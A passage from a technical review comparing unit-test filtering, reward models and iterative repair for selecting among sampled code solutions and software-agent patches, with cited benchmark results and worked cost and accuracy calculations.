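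On CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted candidate saved 5% to 25% of the compute budget and achieved almost the same accuracy. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a percentage point.

SPLIT does not count the compute used to run tests, and it does not cover revision. Its pilot also has to resemble the problems and generators the system will face. In a test on coding agents, small pilots made up of older systems led to serious underestimates of what newer ones could solve.

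### Which method suits which conditions

No study cited here compares all three methods with the same generator, problems and budget. Ma and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues leave out revision, Yang and colleagues don't include a trained reward model, and Li and colleagues test only older learned scorers. Yang and colleagues also list 11 earlier controlled studies. Two of these include code, but neither includes revision. Any overall ranking therefore combines results from different models and problems.

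The evidence is strongest for selecting programs with visible tests, when such tests exist. Running them requires no extra model calls, and this method worked well both with 50 candidate programs and a 2023 model and with two or three candidates and 2026 models. Sampling a few programs and filtering them with visible tests is the natural baseline for methods that use more compute.

Without visible tests, the choice is between generated tests and a reward model trained on code. The two were about equally accurate at N = 8, so the choice can depend on practical constraints. A reward model suits a system that needs fast answers or has no safe place to run code. Generated tests are better for large pools, provided that tests from the same generator have been found to favour correct programs on similar problems. For chat and other tasks where the answer can't be executed, only the reward model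 is usable, with a moderate N.

Revision makes most sense when feedback is reliable and a correction is much shorter than a new answer. Suppose a program is 10,000 tokens long and the model can fix it with a 200-token explanation and a 100-token edit. At the prices above, a new program costs 10,100 units and a repair costs 2,900, mostly for reading. If 30% of new programs are correct and reliable tests check every version, a repair has to succeed only about 10% of the time to be as good a use of the budget as a new program. With the 400-token programs used earlier, even the first repair costs more than a new program, so it has to succeed more often than a new program does.

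## Combining the methods

Each of the three methods has a weakness that another can offset. Unit tests give evidence of how a program behaves, but many programs can tie by passing the same tests. A reward model can break these ties because it rarely gives two programs the same score, but it may score a plausible but incorrect program highest. Neither method can select a correct program if the candidate pool contains none, but refinement can create one.

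Refinement helps most on hard problems. Suppose only 1% of new programs are correct, and a repair guided by a failed visible test succeeds 5% of the time. Generating 16 programs gives 15% coverage, and attempting one repair on each failing program raises it to 63%. At the rates used earlier, the computation for those repairs could instead generate about 19 more programs, which would raise coverage only to 30%.

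Combining two selectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Of the four programs that try to find the second-largest value, program A is wrong but passes the visible test and has the highest reward score, so filtering with that test and then ranking by score still returns A. A sound test on [7, 7, 4] rejects A and leaves only B, the correct program.

### Filtering with tests, then ranking

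The earlier worked cases show how much a filter can do. The reward model overrates 1% of candidates, and the tests accept 3 out of every 70 wrong programs. If the tests catch overrated programs as often as other wrong ones, they remove 96% of them, and the misleading share falls from 1% to 0.043%. Let δ be the share of candidates that are overrated and also pass the tests. When the reward model ranks only the survivors,

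accuracy = (1 − δ)^N − (0.7 − δ)^N.

| N | Reward model alone | Random pick from programs that pass | Tests, then reward model (δ = 0.043%) | Tests, then reward model (δ = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| 16 | 85% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| 64 | 53% | 91% | 97% | 73% |
| 256 | 8% | 91% | 90% | 28% |

With the filter and δ = 0.043%, accuracy peaks at 99% near N = 19 and falls to 50% at about N = 1,600. With the reward model alone, it falls to 50% at N = 69.

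In the last column, half of the overrated programs pass the tests. This may be more realistic, because a reward model is likely to overrate programs that are nearly correct, and those programs also pass most tests. In this column, with more than about 20 candidates, using the reward model to rank the programs that pass is worse than picking one of them at random.

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured the combination on real programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 128 programs per problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, with or without a filter. The alternative to the reward model was to choose the program text that appeared most often after automatic formatting. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy.

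| Selection | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% |
| Reward model | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| One test, then reward model | 16.9% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

The tests account for most of the improvement. On CodeContests, filtering with ten tests added almost 12 points to the reward model's accuracy, but replacing the vote with the reward model after the filter added only 0.9. That replacement added 2.3 points when the programs came from a generator with 14 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the vote did better than the reward model, which had been trained on CodeContests and school mathematics problems. A reward model may therefore be useful for choosing among the programs left after filtering only on the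 kind of problem it was trained on.

The filter used the first tests from each benchmark's own suite, so these results assume tests known to be correct. Few users have ten such tests, but a single test gave most of the gain on CodeContests, so the filter may also help with problems that come with only one or two examples.

The kind of filter matters too. Removing programs with syntax errors raised the reward model's accuracy on CodeContests only from 6.3% to 6.6%, because the model already ranked most of these programs near the bottom. It was much worse at detecting small errors in otherwise plausible code. For example, Python programs that used the wrong division operator (`/` or `//`) made up 2.9% of all candidates and 3.4% of the reward model's top 16, so the model did not penalise the mistake.

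Orlanski and colleagues also report that the programs the tests removed had an average rank of 65 out of 128, and they conclude that the reward model had ranked these programs too high. On CodeContests, this is weak evidence because ten tests removed 90% to 97% of programs. The removed programs would have had an average rank of about 66 to 71 even if the reward model had ranked every surviving program above them.

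Filtering can also save time. On CodeContests, the reward model alone processed 23 programs per second. Running ten tests first raised this to 66, because few programs were left to score. Ten tests followed by a vote processed 121 programs per second, and the full test suite processed 3. When a few tests run this fast, a vote among the remaining programs is a strong alternative to a reward model.

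### Debugging first, then finding inputs that separate programs

Refinement can come before selection. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, describe a method of the same name that combines sampling, debugging and selection for programming problems:

1. The model writes 16 programs.
2. It debugs each one on the visible tests for up to two rounds, stopping when the program passes.
3. A model writes test inputs, and the system groups the programs by their outputs.
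4. For each pair of groups, the model takes one program from each and writes inputs on which the two should differ. The system runs both, and the model uses the outputs to decide which program is better.
5. The system returns a random program from the group that won the most comparisons.

Step 4 is the main new idea. A model comparing programs A and B might write the input [7, 7, 4], for which A returns 7 and B returns 4. It then decides which output fits the problem statement, without having to predict an expected output in advance, which is where many generated tests go wrong. The extra selection is necessary because passing the visible tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct after it has been revised until it passes them.

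The table shows accuracy on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. The vote groups 16 programs by matching outputs and chooses one from the largest group. The debugging column shows results for debugging that starts from one program.

| Generator | One program | Vote among 16 | Debugging one program | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
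| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

S\* did best for all 12 models in the study, including reasoning models. But it used more computation than either alternative, and it first applied a simple filter based on the visible tests, which the vote, as the paper describes it, did not. These differences may explain part of its lead.

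A separate experiment varied only the selection method, using eight debugged programs per problem and four generators. Picking at random from the programs that passed the visible tests gave a correct program 53.8% of the time on average. Asking a model to compare the code without running it gave 55.7%, and writing distinguishing inputs gave 57.5%. The paper reports an average of 53.1% for ordinary generated tests and concludes that they don't help, but its four individual results average 55.3%, and none is below the result for visible tests alone. Distinguishing inputs still did best for every generator, though by less than the reported average suggests. The team ran each experiment only once.

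On CodeContests, S\* raised o1-mini's accuracy from 32.7% to 48.5%, with coverage of 58.2%, leaving a selection gap of almost 10 points. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 10 for 5 groups to 120 for 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to minimise compute.

### Selecting among agents' attempts

For a software agent, a candidate is a whole attempt at fixing an issue in a code repository, ending in a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. An agent that can run the code also refines its work during the attempt. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.5 solved 80.2% of SWE-bench Verified when it could run the repository's code and 69.5% when it couldn't.

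A selector for such attempts can run the repository's existing tests to see whether the patch broke something, run new tests for the reported bug, or score the full record of what the agent wrote and did.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared these sources of evidence in *R2E-Gym*, using 26 attempts per issue from a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained one model to explore the repository and write tests for the issue. They trained another, the reward model, to read an attempt and estimate the probability that it succeeded.

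| Selection on SWE-bench Verified | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Reward model alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reward model and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reward model, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Coverage | 64.4% |

Accuracy with either selector alone soon levelled off as the number of attempts grew. Combining them raised accuracy to more than 7 points above that of either alone, a clear difference on 500 issues, but still left a selection gap of 13 points.

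The two selectors failed in different ways, which explains why combining them worked. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug or failed on the correct fix. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The reward model made finer distinctions but relied heavily on the record of the agent's work, including the agent's own commentary. When Jain and colleagues trained it on patches alone, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though only the patch determines whether the issue is fixed. Leaving out only the agent's written thoughts lowered accuracy to 41.4%. In one failed attempt, the reward model predicted success and gave most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked, so a confidently wrong agent can mislead this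 kind of selector.

The combined method uses the reward model twice. It first discards all but the attempts with the highest reward scores, then keeps those that do best on the repository's existing tests. It ranks the rest by

number of generated tests passed + reward score.

The reward score lies between 0 and 1, so it can only break ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. For example, a patch that passes eight tests with a score of 0.2 ranks above one that passes seven with a score of 0.9. The first step limits the harm from misleading tests, because a poor patch that happens to pass them may already have been removed. It raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.0%, but the gain is only six issues and could be noise.

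More tests may be a better use of computation than more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, whereas five more runs of the test-writing model raised it to 49.3%. The test-writing runs usually took much less computation than new attempts. The two results differ by less than one percentage point, so the saving in computation is the stronger argument for more tests.

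Selection can take a lot of computation, because each attempt is long. In *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), generating 16 attempts with the agent model DeepSWE-Preview took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them with a similar combined selector took about 1,050,000. Most of the selector's tokens came from a reward model reading all 16 attempts. Han and colleagues replaced this first reading with a filter that reuses the generator's internal states, comparing them with stored states from earlier successes and failures. This cut the selector's tokens by 62%, while accuracy went from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of four issues. The filter works only with models whose internal states the developer can access.

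### What a good best-of-N result leaves unmeasured

A reward model can select the right attempt at each issue even if its scores can't be compared across issues or read as probabilities of success. Suppose it scores a successful attempt 0.9 and a failed one 0.8 on an easy issue, and 0.3 and 0.2 on a hard one. It selects correctly on both, even though the failed attempt on the easy issue scores higher than the successful one on the hard issue.

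Two other measures reveal such problems. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 75% in this example. *Calibration* is how closely scores match success rates. With good calibration, about 80% of attempts that score 0.8 succeed.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that two reward models with almost the same best-of-N gains (4.7 and 4.5 points) differed by 0.095 in AUC, and that one had about three times the calibration error of the other. When the team used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, performance improved steadily with one model, but training collapsed with the other. Calibration also matters for a system that returns no patch when every score is low.

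Conversely, a reward model with a high AUC across many issues may still select poorly. It can achieve that AUC mostly by recognising easy issues and giving attempts at them high scores, even if it can't tell which attempt at a particular issue is correct.

Accuracy generally improved as N, the number of attempts to choose from, rose to 32 when the reward model was trained on more than 20,000 attempts, but it sometimes fell when the model was trained on fewer than 5,000. Shum and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt that the reward model scores too highly, which is the same weakness as in the 1% case.

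A more basic failure occurs when an attempt is too long for the reward model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of attempts, and best-of-32 accuracy was 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and accuracy reached 74.4%.

The final reward model, SWE-RM, raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% with 32 attempts, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best test-based selector reached 54.6% and 67.6%, respectively. A reward model with more training data and a longer context window can therefore clearly outperform generated tests, although the two methods nearly tied in R2E-Gym.

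### Predicting the test report

Another approach is to have a model predict test results. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a report on which tests would pass and then give a verdict of success or failure. Their selector collects three verdicts per attempt and returns the attempt with the highest average.

With eight attempts per issue, this selector raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two existing reward models reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. The first levelled off after about five attempts and the second fluctuated after three, though with 500 issues, changes of a point or two may be noise. Sun and colleagues attribute their selector's advantage to its step-by-step prediction of the tests.

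However, the selector's prompt includes the reference fix and the hidden tests, which the other two reward models don't see and which aren't available for an open bug. The comparison therefore doesn't show that predicted test reports would beat ordinary reward models on a new issue. Still, the result shows that a model that knows the tests can imitate a test run well enough to rank patches, which is useful for training agents without building a working environment for every repository.

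### Selection with stronger models

Single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified have improved greatly since the R2E-Gym experiments. Ludwig and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter agent from Qwen2.5-Coder, the same family of base models that R2E-Gym used, and it solves 62.2% of issues in one attempt. R2E-Gym's agent needed 26 attempts and its combined selector to reach 51.0%. MiniMax-M2.5, released in February 2026, scores 80.2%, which is higher than any of the best-of-N results above, and newer models have probably scored higher still.

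Selection still helped the agents that Ludwig and colleagues trained, but helped the strongest one least. Using openly available reward models to choose among 32 attempts raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points for the smaller agents and by 4.5 for the largest. The selection gap was as large as 15 points at 16 attempts and kept widening with more attempts, so better selectors could have raised accuracy much more. The gap can be far smaller for a strong system, as in the experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, where it was 2.6 points.

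These experiments don't establish whether selection still helps the leading models of late 2026. If a model solves 80% of issues in one attempt, selection can add at most 20 points, and less if some issues defeat every attempt. Small gains at high scores are also hard to interpret on this benchmark, because the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests. A developer can measure the possible benefit by running a new model several times on a sample of issues with trusted tests. The difference between its coverage and its average single-attempt accuracy is the most that choosing among those attempts could add.
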